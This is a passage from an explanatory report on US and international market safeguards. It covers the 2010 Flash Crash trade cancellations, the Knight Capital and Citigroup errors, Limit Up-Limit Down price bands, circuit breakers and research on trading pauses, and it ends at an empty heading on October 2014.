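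These were mostly broad, ordinary funds. The Vanguard Total Stock Market fund, which holds shares across the whole US market, followed the market down and part of the way back up with a small gap between its buying and selling prices. Just before 2:55, its buyers disappeared. At 2:55:32 it traded at 15 cents, against $56.88 at 2:00, although the shares it held had been recovering for several minutes. An investor with a stop order at $50, placed to limit a loss to about 12%, could have lost nearly the whole investment.

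Arbitrage should have prevented that price, since the holdings were worth hundreds of times as much. But a market maker needs reliable prices for a fund's holdings to value the fund, and it must be able to sell those holdings, or something similar, to protect itself until the swap. With some holdings in slow mode and others trading at absurd prices, market makers could not confidently value the funds or hedge. The staffs suspected that the inability to hedge contributed to the shortage. Bond funds mostly escaped the severe falls, which fits this explanation because the extreme prices were in shares.

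Neither small size nor thin trading explains the pattern well. Exchanges cancelled trades in about 16% of the smallest quarter of funds by assets, but in about 31% of the rest. One affected fund, which tracks the Russell 2000 index of smaller companies, traded 195 million shares that day. The staffs also compared how the large firms that swap ETF shares for the funds' holdings behaved in affected and unaffected funds. Data from four fund managers showed no clear difference, though the samples were very small.

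Another suspected cause was a failure of the links between exchanges. If one exchange repeatedly takes more than a second to answer orders, others may stop sending orders to it, a step known as self-help. Nasdaq and a smaller exchange in its group declared self-help against NYSE Arca, the main listing venue for almost all ETFs, shortly before 2:40. SEC slides show that BATS followed at 2:49 and the National Stock Exchange at 2:51. NYSE Arca denied having problems that would justify this. The preliminary report noted that brokers could still send orders straight to NYSE Arca, which makes the early declarations unlikely to have been the main cause. The later declarations came after thousands of the extreme trades had taken place.

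The ETF managers told the SEC that they had no significant problems running their funds that day, and they calculated the value of the holdings at 4:00 as usual. An investor who held an ETF and did not sell lost no more than the market's fall for the day.

### How quotes returned

Firms resumed quoting realistic buying and selling prices at different times for different securities, as they finished checking their data and switched their programs back on. Realistic quotes returned within seconds for Accenture but took about ten minutes for the iShares Russell 1000 Growth fund, which holds shares in large US companies. The fund's buying prices collapsed just before 2:46, and for about three minutes its shares traded at prices from less than a cent to $20. There was then almost no trading for two minutes. When trading picked up, quotes varied widely at first, but by 2:56 the gap between them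 had narrowed and the price had regained about 90% of its fall.

Some securities traded at extreme prices much later. The Sotheby's trade at almost $100,000 took place at 2:57:08. At 2:58:14, when the E-mini had been recovering for nearly 13 minutes, a fund of foreign shares sold for less than a cent. An hour earlier, it had traded at about $51. According to the final report of the CFTC and the SEC, most securities were trading at sensible prices again by about 3:00.

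## Cancelling trades: what was undone in 2010 and what later cases left standing

By 3:00 p.m. on 6 May 2010 most prices were sensible again, but the trades at a cent and at $100,000 still stood. After the close, officials from the stock exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, agreed which trades to cancel. Schapiro told the Senate Banking Committee that they decided, under exchange rules, to cancel any trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price 60% or more away from the security's last price at or before 2:40. In a notice quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *NASDAQ Cancels Trades On 296 Companies* (2010), Nasdaq cited Rule 11890(b) and said it was acting "on its own motion", so investors did not have to complain first. Calculated Risk's *NASDAQ to Cancel Certain Trades* (2010) relayed a Reuters report of the news at 6:53 p.m.

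The exchanges and FINRA cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities. The CFTC and SEC staffs valued the 5.6 million shares involved at $212.4 million, based on prices at 2:40 p.m. In the previous five weeks the exchanges had cancelled an average of about 118 trades a day.

The 60% rule accounts for all but six of the cancelled trades inside the 20-minute window. But the staffs' list also includes 2,301 trades from after 3:00, and about half of those were less than 60% away from the 2:40 price. The exchanges may have cancelled them after ordinary reviews of single trades, which used much lower thresholds.

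### Who got their shares back

Suppose a share was worth $50 at 2:40 and the threshold for cancelling trades after a price fall was $20. An investor who sold 100 shares at $19.90 had the trade cancelled, so they got the shares back and returned the $1,990. Another investor who sold 100 shares at $20.50 kept the $2,050, but by the time the price was back at $50 they had lost $2,950, which they would have avoided by selling for 60 cents less per share.

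The exchanges set the threshold at 60% that afternoon. Their rules at the time let them choose any threshold of 10% or more for an event involving five or more securities. For smaller incidents they typically used 10% to 20%. The exchange BATS later explained that choosing the percentage had delayed the announcement, according to the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Changes Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010).

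SEC slides show how many sales the choice affected. The table covers trades between 2:40 and 3:00 at least 10% below the 2:40 price.

| Sale price below the 2:40 price by | Trades | Amount sellers received | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20% | 63,890 | $522 million | stood |
| 20 to 30% | 12,923 | $85 million | stood |
| 30 to 40% | 6,112 | $30 million | stood |
| 40 to 50% | 2,519 | $10 million | stood |
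| 50 to 60% | 1,682 | $8 million | stood |
| 60% or more | 14,473 | $8 million | cancelled |

(The last row is smaller than the exchanges' own count, probably because the slides leave out trades that venues reported out of order.)

A 30% threshold would have undone about 10,300 more of these sales, and a 10% threshold about 87,000 more. The limits of each row imply that the sellers whose trades stood received between $107 million and $210 million less than they would have at 2:40 prices. Part of that shortfall reflects the general fall in the market. The cancellations removed the most extreme losses, but the shortfall on the trades that stood was in the same range as the total value of the shares in the cancelled trades.

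Kiplinger's *Will Flash Crash Trades Stand?* found investors frustrated because their losses fell just short of the threshold for cancelling trades, and bargain hunters furious at losing a windfall. They had no right of appeal.

### What a cancellation does to a buyer

Cancellations could leave bargain hunters with a loss instead of a profit. Themis Trading, a brokerage firm, gave the example of a share that fell from $20 to $3 and closed at $18. Someone buys it at $3 and sells it at $14 as it recovers, for an apparent profit of $11. The purchase was 85% below the starting price, so the exchange cancels it. The sale was only 30% below, so it stands. The trader has now sold a share they don't own and has to buy one to deliver. If they buy it at $18, they lose $4.

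This trader acted as one would want someone to act in a crash, buying when almost nobody else would and then selling a share to another buyer as the price recovered. Cancelling the trade at $3 spared the seller a loss but shifted part of the cost to the trader who had bought from them.

Four firms that wrote to the SEC that summer, including the asset manager BlackRock and the high-frequency trader Getco, wanted venues to correct the price of a bad trade instead of cancelling it. If the exchange had changed the price of the $3 purchase to, say, $8, the buyer would still have had a share to deliver and a $6 profit, and the original seller would have received $5 more. But the seller would not have got the share back, and someone would have had to decide the right price.

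CME had none of these problems, because it cancelled no index futures trades. CME Group pointed out that all its trades from the crash had settled by 10 May, while many share trades had not. That comparison is slightly unfair to the share market, since share trades from 6 May were not due to settle until 11 May. But the clearing house for US shares did have to postpone its end-of-day processing on 6 May, largely because so many trades had been cancelled. Its members all made their payments on time the next morning.

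### Does the risk of cancellation drive buyers away?

Many trading firms told the CFTC and SEC staffs that uncertainty about which trades would be cancelled affected how they traded, and the staffs listed this among the lessons of their final report, reprinted in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010). Firms complained that the exchanges had cancelled only trades more than 60% away from the reference price, and that the process for choosing that threshold was opaque. Getco added that a firm may stop trading until it knows which of its trades will survive, or trade more to hedge positions it might turn out to have.

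The evidence that fear of cancellation deterred buyers comes from interviews and letters, and the firms had an interest in keeping profitable trades. Nobody measured how many buy orders this fear removed on 6 May. But the effect is plausible, and it would be strongest in the securities that had fallen furthest, where cancellation was most likely and buyers were scarcest.

The obvious reply is that the trouble lay in the uncertainty, and that fixed thresholds would cure it. A firm that knows in advance that an exchange will cancel trades at 30% or more below a known price can safely buy at 29% below. The SEC accepted this argument, and on 10 September 2010 it approved new rules that removed most of the exchanges' discretion:

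| Situation | Exchanges cancel trades at least this far from the reference price |
|---|---|
| 20 or more securities affected within five minutes | 30% |
| 5 to 19 securities affected within five minutes | 10% |
| Trades that slip through before a pause in a single share reaches every venue | 10% for shares up to $25, 5% up to $50, 3% above $50 |

For smaller incidents, the thresholds remained 10%, 5% and 3%, and the exchanges could still consider other circumstances. They generally had to act within 30 minutes of detecting the error.

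Even with fixed percentages, a buyer cannot know during an incident whether a trade will stand, because the percentage that applies depends on how many securities turn out to be involved. If a buyer pays $34 for a share with a reference price of $40, which is 15% below, the exchange cancels the purchase if the incident involves 12 securities but lets it stand if it involves 25. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, worried that a trader might deliberately cause a bad trade in one more stock to push an incident into the category of 20 or more securities. In those incidents the exchanges also kept the right to choose the moment from which they took the reference price, which annoyed BlackRock. BATS conceded that its rules did not give complete certainty in advance, but called them a significant improvement.

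Fixed thresholds also discourage firms from buying beyond them. A firm gains nothing from a purchase at 31% below the reference price if the trade will be cancelled, so the order book may be emptiest at the prices where cancellation is meant to protect sellers.

### From the 2010 rules to the present ones

According to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* (2011), ten exchanges adopted common standards in October 2009 to make cancellations predictable, but the crash seven months later showed how much discretion the exchanges still had. The September 2010 rules began as a trial that was to end that December, and the SEC kept extending it.

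Themis Trading's *More Robot Dancing and Flash Crashing* describes one case in which exchanges applied the new thresholds. At 4:57 p.m. one day, after the regular session, a group of healthcare shares traded on Nasdaq at nonsensical prices. About 50 minutes later, Nasdaq cancelled the trades that were 30% or more away from the earlier prices, and two other exchange operators followed. Themis was unimpressed by the 30% threshold.

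The thresholds did not end the uncertainty either. On 24 August 2015, US shares and ETFs swung wildly at the open. Market makers were again unsure how the exchanges would apply their rules, as Reggie Browne, head of ETF trading at Cantor Fitzgerald, recalled in Markets Media's *Exchanges Plan ‘Clearly Erroneous’ Revamp* (2016). By then US shares had price bands, which stop a share from trading too far from its recent average price. The big exchange operators therefore planned a simpler rule, under which any trade inside the bands would stand. Browne said that clearer rules let him commit capital in the most volatile markets without fearing that his trades would be undone.

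The SEC approved permanent rules along these lines in 2022. During regular hours, the exchanges now review a trade in a share with price bands mainly when the bands were not in force or a system fault let the trade through outside them. The main protection against absurd prices now applies before a trade rather than after it, as several firms had asked for in 2010. Cancellation remains as a backstop. In January 2023, after a mistake caused it to skip the opening auctions in many shares, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in about 250 of them.

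### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

In 2010 Knight Capital, one of the largest market makers in US shares, asked the SEC for a principles-based approach to bad trades instead of numerical thresholds. In 2012 those thresholds determined how much Knight had to pay for its own trading mistake.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012 the firm installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched it on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter that stopped the function when an order was complete. When the market opened on 1 August, ordinary customer orders started the old function on the eighth server, which kept sending out small orders even after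 the customers' orders had been filled. Knight's staff did not know the cause, and at one point they made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly.

The fault ran for about 45 minutes. In trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion. By the time it had closed these positions, Knight had lost more than $460 million.

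Since the incident affected more than 20 securities, the 30% threshold applied. Knight's orders had moved many prices by 5% or 10%, but few by 30%, so the exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks. If Knight had pushed a $20 share up to $23, for instance, its purchases at that price would have stood, but they would have been cancelled if the incident had affected only ten stocks. Knight reportedly asked for wider cancellations, and Schapiro refused.

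There was a good case for refusing, since most of the people who traded with Knight did so at believable prices and had no reason to suspect an error. Cancelling four million trades, nearly 200 times as many as in 2010, would have left many of them in the position of the trader who bought at $3 and sold at $14. A trader posting on the NexusFi forum as liquidcci was glad that Knight had to keep its trades, and hoped this would push fast firms to clean up their programs once they knew that a mistake could wipe them out.

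Knight nearly failed. Five days later, a group of investors including Getco invested $400 million in return for most of the company, and Knight merged with Getco the following year.

The SEC's response focused on brokers' controls. After the Flash Crash it had adopted the market access rule, which brokers had to follow from July 2011. The rule requires a broker with access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to stop orders that appear erroneous or exceed preset credit or capital limits. Nasdaq had already settled with 20 firms over inadequate safeguards against erroneous orders in June 2010, for $10,000 each, Bloomberg Law reports.

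In October 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. It found that Knight had no check comparing orders about to leave its router with the orders that had come in, and that the capital limit on the account that accumulated the unwanted shares did not block further orders. Knight also had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails mentioning the error, but nobody treated them as alerts. Either a check on outgoing orders or a capital limit that blocked them could have reduced the loss far more than cancellation did.

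### The European fall of 2 May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, creating a basket worth $444 billion. Citigroup's systems blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to a program designed to sell it over the rest of the day.

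The trader noticed and cancelled the order after the program had sold $1.4 billion, less than 1% of what it had received. Those sales pushed down share prices across Europe. The fall was worst in the Nordic countries, where Stockholm's main index lost about 8% within minutes before recovering most of the loss.

Nasdaq, which runs the Stockholm exchange, found no fault in its own systems and let the trades stand. Although the cause was an obvious error, an investor whose stop order sold at the bottom could not get the trade cancelled, because the error was in the size of an order and the resulting prices were not absurdly low. Citigroup lost about $50 million. Two years later British regulators fined it £61.6 million. They found that it had no control that would have rejected the whole basket, and that the trader could dismiss a pop-up list of 711 warnings without scrolling through it.

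The amount sold differed greatly from both the intended sale and the mistaken basket. Luck played a part in the outcome, but the partial block and the instruction to spread the sale over the day gave the trader time to act. As with Knight, stopping the orders mattered more than cancelling the trades.

### Counterparties, authority and time

The exchanges could undo trades in 2010 because they knew who had made them. Each trade had a broker on each side, and both brokers were bound by the exchange's rules and knew their customers. If the buyer had been anonymous or not bound by those rules, the exchange could have declared the trade void but could not have recovered the shares.

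A common authority matters because traders buy on one venue and sell on another. Suppose Nasdaq had set its threshold for cancelling trades at 30% below the 2:40 price, and other exchanges had set theirs at 60%. A firm that bought a share on Nasdaq at 45% below that price and sold it elsewhere at 40% below would have had its purchase cancelled but still owed the share it had sold. In 2010 the exchanges and FINRA, under a single regulator, avoided this by agreeing on one standard. The Citigroup sale, by contrast, reached exchanges in several countries, and the British authorities that punished the bank had no power over trades in Stockholm.

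A trade is easier to cancel before it settles, because the clearing house can remove it from the list of what each broker owes. After settlement, the buyer has the shares and the seller has the money, and someone has to get both back. By then the buyer may have sold the shares, or the seller may have spent the money or gone bankrupt.

In 2010 US share trades settled after three business days. The period fell to two days in September 2017 and to one on 28 May 2024. A trade made on Thursday 6 May 2010 was due to settle the following Tuesday; under the present rule it would settle on the Friday. The exchanges announced their decision less than four hours after the window closed, so one day would have been long enough to cancel the trades, but would have left little time to dispute the threshold. On some blockchains a trade settles within seconds, which leaves no time for such a dispute. A benefit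 of a shorter period is that either side has less time to fail before it has paid or delivered.

An exchange can sometimes cancel trades even after they should have settled. In June 2010, several brokerage accounts received ten times the correct number of shares in a US Bancorp preferred stock, and investors traded the stock for three days at about $80 a share when it should have cost about $800. The New York Stock Exchange first ruled that the trades would stand, but on 27 July it reversed itself and cancelled them, more than a month after they were due to settle. It could do this because it knew the brokers on both sides and had authority over them. But it had to reinterpret its own deadline to do so, and during those weeks nobody who had traded the stock could be sure what they owned.

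## Trading halts since 2010: how they work and how they performed

On 10 June 2010, five weeks after the Flash Crash, the SEC (2010) approved rules that paused trading in an individual share for five minutes on every US venue if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Brokers could therefore no longer avoid a halt by sending orders elsewhere, as they had done on 6 May when the New York Stock Exchange went into slow mode.

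At first the pauses covered only stocks in the S&P 500. In September 2010 the exchanges added some ETFs and the stocks in the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies. They added all other listed shares in the summer of 2011. For less actively traded shares the trigger was 30% or 50%, as Cui and Gozluklu note in *Intraday Rallies and Crashes* (2016).

A ban on stub quotes took effect in December 2010. According to the SEC (2010), market makers in shares covered by the pauses had to quote within 8% of the best price on any exchange, or within 20% near the open and the close. The limit for other shares was 30%. If the highest bid for a covered share was $40, a market maker's own bid had to be at least $36.80, where before it could have been one cent. But the limit moves with the best bid, so the rule didn't require market makers to stop a price from falling. If other buyers leave and the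 best bid drops to $30, a bid of $27.60 satisfies the rule.

The single-share pauses could begin only after a trade had happened at a bad price, as SEC economists Moise and Flaherty (2017) point out in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*. One mistaken order could therefore stop trading in a healthy share, and the exchange still had to decide whether to cancel the trade. From April 2013 the exchanges replaced the pauses with price bands, officially called Limit Up-Limit Down, which are meant to prevent such trades.

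### Price bands on a $100 share

Two data processors combine the quotes and trades from all US share venues and calculate the bands. They average the prices of a share's trades over the previous five minutes to get a reference price. For a large company's share with a reference price of $100, the bands are 5% either side, at $95 and $105, and no venue may trade the share outside them. The processors change the reference price only when the average is at least 1% away from it, and at most once every 30 seconds.

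Suppose heavy selling hits this share at 11:00. The table shows one possible sequence.

| Time | Highest bid | Lowest offer | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00:00 | $95.40 | $95.50 | Normal trading |
| 11:00:01 | $94.80 | $95.00 | A limit state begins |
| 11:00:16 | $94.80 | $95.00 | The listing exchange pauses trading on all venues |
| 11:05:16 | | | An auction reopens the share at $93.00, and the new bands are $88.35 and $97.65 |

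In the limit state, trades can happen at $95 but no lower. The bid at $94.80 is visible, but nobody can sell to it. If buyers take every share on offer at $95 within 15 seconds, or the sellers withdraw their offers, normal trading resumes. Otherwise, trading pauses for five minutes, because most people need longer than 15 seconds to respond, even though a market maker's program does not. During the pause, traders can enter, change and cancel orders, but no venue matches them. The share's main listing exchange then holds an auction to find a single reopening price.

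Most limit states end without a pause. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) lists 97,195 limit states that year and 10,763 pauses, about one for every nine limit states. (The committee consists of the exchanges and FINRA, which run the bands.) The ratio suggests that most shortages of buyers or sellers last only seconds, though many would presumably have ended as quickly without the rule. About 65% of the pauses were in shares of smaller companies priced at $3 or more, a group that makes up 41% of the securities covered.

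The bands limit how fast a price can fall, but a slower fall can still be large. Suppose a share drops from $100 by a steady $1 a minute. If its trades are evenly spread, the five-minute average is roughly the price two and a half minutes earlier, so the share is never more than about $3.50 below its reference price. The lower band is always further below the reference price than that, so the share could reach $80 after 20 minutes without entering a limit state.

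The bands would not have stopped the fall in the index on 6 May 2010 either, because a share that fell in step with the index would have stayed inside a 5% band. But they would have prevented the one-cent trades. With a reference price of $38, for example, nobody could have sold Accenture below $36.10.

### The limits now in force

The width of a share's band depends on the share's price and which of two tiers it is in. Tier 1 contains the S&P 500, the Russell 1000 and the more actively traded ETFs, except those that use borrowing or derivatives to multiply an index's moves. Tier 2 contains nearly everything else.

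| Tier and previous closing price | Band either side of the reference price | In the last 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1, above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| Tier 2, above $3 | 10% | 10% |
| Either tier, $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 40% |
| Either tier, below $0.75 | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less | doubled |

These bands apply from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. In August 2026 the SEC also approved bands for the overnight trading that exchanges planned to start on 6 December. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets them at 20% for most shares, from 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m. Exchanges calculate them once a night from the official close and the last sale as of 7:45 p.m., using the lower price for the lower limit and the higher price for the upper limit. A share that closed at $100 and last sold for $97 could trade overnight between $77.60 and $120.

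Hitting an overnight band does not start a pause, but the listing exchange may halt the share for the rest of the night, until more buyers and sellers are around. Neither set of bands covers the hours from 4:00 to 9:30 a.m. or from 4:00 to 8:00 p.m. The exchanges set the overnight bands to end at 4:00 a.m. so that prices could respond freely to the results companies often publish before the market opens.

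The market-wide circuit breaker also changed in 2013. It now uses the S&P 500 instead of the Dow. A fall of 7% or 13% from the previous close stops all share trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The S&P 500 fell by more than 8% on 6 May 2010, so the present rule would have stopped the whole market before Accenture traded at a cent.

### 24 August 2015: more than a thousand pauses in a morning

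Novick, De Jesus and colleagues at the fund manager BlackRock considered Monday 24 August 2015 the first real test of these rules (*US Equity Market Structure*, 2015). Share prices had been falling around the world, and US shares opened sharply lower. SEC staff later studied the morning in a research note, the opening pages of which appear in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. SPY, the largest ETF that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2% below Friday's close and was 7.8% below it by 9:35. By 9:40 it was back above its opening price.

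Other funds did far worse than SPY. The iShares Core S&P 500 fund, which holds the same shares, briefly traded about 26% below Friday's close. Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times that day in 471 securities. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of the pauses were in 327 ETFs and similar products, an average of more than three each.

Sellers faced a market with very few buyers. SEC staff found that in the opening minutes, depth near the best price was more than 70% below normal for the largest companies and more than 90% below normal for funds. Trading volume in the largest companies was over five times its usual level. Much of the selling seemed to come from people who paid little attention to how far the price had already fallen.

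Arbitrage failed for much the same reasons as in 2010. Many shares on the New York Stock Exchange opened late because staff set opening prices partly by hand on volatile days. By 9:35 the exchange had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 stocks, so market makers again struggled to value the funds that held them. Hedging was also difficult because the E-mini had hit its 5% limit before the open and did not trade from 9:25 to 9:30. A rule that restricts short selling after a steep fall had taken effect for more than 2,000 securities, so a firm that bought a fund could not freely short the shares it held.

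Late openings cannot fully explain the trouble. InvestmentNews reports that a large fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 also swung violently, although every Nasdaq share had opened on time. The trouble was severe but far from universal, as about 80% of exchange-traded products went through the day without a pause.

The pauses then slowed the recovery. Suppose a fund's holdings were worth $95 a share and its shares had dropped to $70. At the time, bands were twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of trading, so with a reference price of $70, the fund's upper band was 10% higher, at $77. When buyers came back and pushed the price to $77, the fund could enter a limit state and then a pause. If it reopened at $77, the next upper band was $84.70, and the one after that $93.17. It might need three five-minute pauses to get back to about the right price. The reopening auctions had price limits too, which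 could keep them from covering the whole distance at once. At 9:45 the bands halved in width, which made further pauses more likely.

The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger because the index it followed, the S&P 500, included outdated prices. The index used prices only from each share's main exchange, so it counted a New York Stock Exchange share at Friday's closing price until that exchange opened it for trading. The official index fell by 5.2% at most, while the shares held by SPY, valued at their latest trades on any venue, fell by 8%. With current prices, the index would have passed the 7% trigger, and all share trading would have stopped for 15 minutes. Outdated prices had distorted the index in the same way on the Monday of the 1987 crash.

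A 2016 amendment changed the reference price used to set the bands for shares that opened without a trade. The processors had been using the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer. If the only bid for a $98 share was $10 and the only offer was $100, the midpoint was $55, and the bands blocked trades near $98. Since the amendment, the processors have used the previous day's close. A 2017 amendment required other venues to wait for the listing exchange to reopen a share after a pause. Previously, they could resume trading ten minutes after the pause began, even if the listing exchange had not managed to reopen the share. If the reopening auction cannot find a price within its limits, the exchange extends the pause by five minutes and widens the limits.

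### 3 June 2024: a fault in the bands

All US venues use the same published price bands, so an error in them affects every venue at once. On the morning of 3 June 2024, after a software update, the processor for stocks listed on the New York exchanges published faulty bands for nearly an hour, and trading paused in about 40 stocks. Berkshire Hathaway's class A shares, worth more than $600,000 each, appeared to trade at $185.10. A correct band of 5 or 10% would have prevented that. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled the trades below about $603,700, using cancellation as a backstop, as is now intended.

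A pause gives people time to think, but it also allows orders without a price limit to accumulate. While Berkshire was paused, customers of Interactive Brokers sent in market orders to buy it, apparently hoping to pay about $185. Few sellers were waiting when trading resumed, and the price rose to about $742,000. The exchange did not cancel those purchases. Interactive Brokers took over many of them from its customers and reported a loss of about $48 million.

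### China's four-day circuit breaker

In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide halt and abandoned it within a week. A fall of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7% ended trading for the day. Both triggers went off on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. On 7 January the circuit breaker stopped the market in its opening minutes (Cui and Gozluklu). When trading resumed, the index's loss grew from 5% to 7% in about a minute. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

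Critics said the rule had caused the selling it was meant to stop. Suppose an investor has to raise cash by the end of the day and the index is down 6%. The investor could normally wait for a better price, but if the market may close at any moment, waiting could leave them stuck with the shares overnight. So the investor sells at once, which brings the index closer to 7% and gives others the same reason to hurry. Economists call this the magnet effect, and a 1994 model by Avanidhar Subrahmanyam shows how it can arise. China's rule left only two percentage points between the first halt and the one that ended trading for the day. The US rule leaves six between its first two halts, and the second lasts only 15 minutes.

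The speed of the last fall on 7 January fits this account, and so does the US halt of October 1997, when prices also soon dropped to the next trigger. But investors in China had other reasons to sell, because the currency was weakening and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Scrapping the rule did not end the decline. The CSI 300 rose by 2% on 8 January, then lost 5% on the next trading day, and Shanghai's main index lost more than a fifth over the month. The rule may well have made people sell sooner, but many would have sold anyway.

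### Market-wide halts in 2020, 2024 and 2025

US exchanges did not use their market-wide circuit breaker between 1997 and March 2020, when the pandemic set it off four times in eight trading days. Each time, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stopped trading for 15 minutes.

| Date | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% down |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% down |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% down |
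| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% down |

The news plainly justified lower prices on all four days, so these were not flash events. On three of the days the market closed below the level at which it had halted, so the halts did not turn prices around. But none of the falls reached the 13% trigger, which counts against the idea that a halt always draws prices toward the next trigger. Four days in one crisis are too few to settle the question. A working group convened by the exchanges judged that the halts had worked as intended, though it was partly judging its members' own rules.

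Asian exchanges have used different kinds of halt. On 5 August 2024, as investors unwound trades financed with cheap yen, Japan's Nikkei 225 index fell 12.4%. The Osaka exchange paused its index futures, but shares in Tokyo kept trading within individual daily price limits. South Korea's exchange stopped share trading for 20 minutes after its main index had fallen more than 8%, and the index still closed down 8.8%. The next day it rose 3.3% and the Nikkei rose 10.2%. Because both markets recovered and only South Korea had halted share trading, it is hard to give the halt much credit.

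On 7 April 2025, after the United States announced broad tariffs, Osaka again paused its index futures, and South Korea suspended computerized sell orders for five minutes. Taiwan had a stricter rule, which barred any share from falling more than 10% in a day. Its main index fell 9.7%, so nearly every large company must have been at its limit, with sellers still waiting at the close. The index lost another 4.0% on the second day and 5.8% on the third. Tokyo's Nikkei fell 7.8% on the first day but rose 6.0% on the second. Taiwan depends heavily on exports to the United States, so its shares may have had more reason to fall, but the limit had probably postponed some of the later selling.

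### What pauses do to extreme prices

Nobody knows how any of these days would have gone without a halt, but pauses in single shares are common enough for economists to make better comparisons. In *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2017) studied all 1,513 pauses on Nasdaq between June 2010 and June 2014, using order book data for each share down to 20 price levels. They compared these pauses with sharp price moves in the same shares before June 2010, when there was no pause rule. The two periods were otherwise similar in volatility and liquidity.

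The pauses tended to break the price trend. Part of this effect came before trading stopped, because traders placed more orders against the move as a price approached the trigger. They did this only while the rule existed. Hautsch and Horvath think that the rule protects such traders. Someone who buys during a rush of selling risks that the sellers know something, and a pause limits how far the price can fall before the buyer can reconsider. During the pause, orders settled quickly around a new level, which was a reasonable guide to prices after trading resumed. The researchers conclude that having a pause matters more than how long it lasts.

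A 2015 study by Brogaard and Roshak found that the Nasdaq pauses made extreme price moves smaller but caused prices to under-react. If bad news justifies a 15% fall, for instance, a pause can delay the full drop.

Moise and Flaherty's results for the price bands are less encouraging. They found that pauses were rarer in Tier 1 and more frequent in Tier 2 under the bands than in the period of single-share pauses. Over the months when the bands covered all shares, Tier 1 had pauses on 18% of days and Tier 2 on every day. After a pause, prices usually returned to within the bands that had applied before it, which suggests that many pauses began with a brief shortage of buyers or sellers rather than news.

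One purpose of the bands was to reduce the number of trades that exchanges had to cancel, but Moise and Flaherty found no such reduction compared with the earlier pauses. Cancellations did become rarer in the first months, when the bands covered only Tier 1, but they fell in Tier 2 as well, so the bands can hardly have been the reason. Once the bands covered everything, cancellations were more frequent than under the single-share pauses. This is a crude measure, however, because the data included every cancelled trade, whatever the reason, and exchanges could still cancel trades at prices inside the bands. The count also gives a sale at 12% below the reference price the same weight as a sale at one cent.

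In a 2026 letter to the SEC, the exchanges wrote that the price bands had reduced the harm from sudden price moves. The bands prevent the most extreme prices almost by design, since a share cannot sell for a cent while a correct band around $38 is in force. It is much less certain that they work better than the simpler pauses of 2010.

### What pauses do to later volatility

Hautsch and Horvath found that the pause rule raised volatility and trading volume before a pause and for up to 30 minutes after it, although regulators had also hoped that pauses would calm trading. The gap between buying and selling prices also widened, which made trading more expensive. They see the rise before the pause as a sign of the magnet effect. This is consistent with their finding that some traders step in against the price move, because others can be rushing to get out at the same time.

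When the London Stock Exchange suspends a share, it reopens trading with an auction that ends at a random moment within a 30-second window, so that nobody can time an order for the last instant. Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, used this randomness to test whether longer auctions helped during July and August 2011, a volatile period. Because chance decided the length, the shares with longer auctions should not have been in worse trouble to begin with. Longer auctions led to noisier prices afterwards, for the same amount of trading, in shares that had been falling, but length made no clear difference for shares that had been rising. The study compares auctions whose lengths differed by at most half a minute, so it cannot show whether a suspension is better than none.

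Brugler and Linton found that prices became more volatile as they neared the limit, which is consistent with the magnet effect. This is weaker evidence than the Nasdaq comparison, because a share usually gets close to its limit by being volatile.

They also studied how a suspension affected other shares by comparing cases in which one of London's 100 largest companies hit its limit with cases in which one very nearly did. After a suspension in a falling share, trading in other companies in the same industry became more orderly, while trading in other industries did not change significantly. They suggest that suspending the most volatile share may keep lenders from demanding more collateral and market makers from pulling back from other shares. In rising markets, suspensions made prices noisier in other shares both inside and outside the industry.

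Cui and Gozluklu found that when trading in a large US company's shares was paused, trading volume and short-term volatility rose abnormally in related shares. They studied 54 pauses between June 2010 and March 2013, excluding any caused by company announcements. The related shares were ones that traders might hold as part of the same strategy as the paused share, such as shares in two companies whose prices usually move together. A trader who has bet on the gap between two share prices can adjust only one side of the bet while trading in the other share is paused.

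The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Brugler and Linton compared suspensions with near misses and separated falls from rises, whereas Cui and Gozluklu chose the shares that arbitrageurs were most likely to trade and analysed falls and rises together. Even in the paused shares, the disturbance lasted only about 20 minutes after trading resumed when there was no news about the company. It lasted more than half an hour when there was news, even a rumour.

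## 15 October 2014: the Treasury price spike and its reversal

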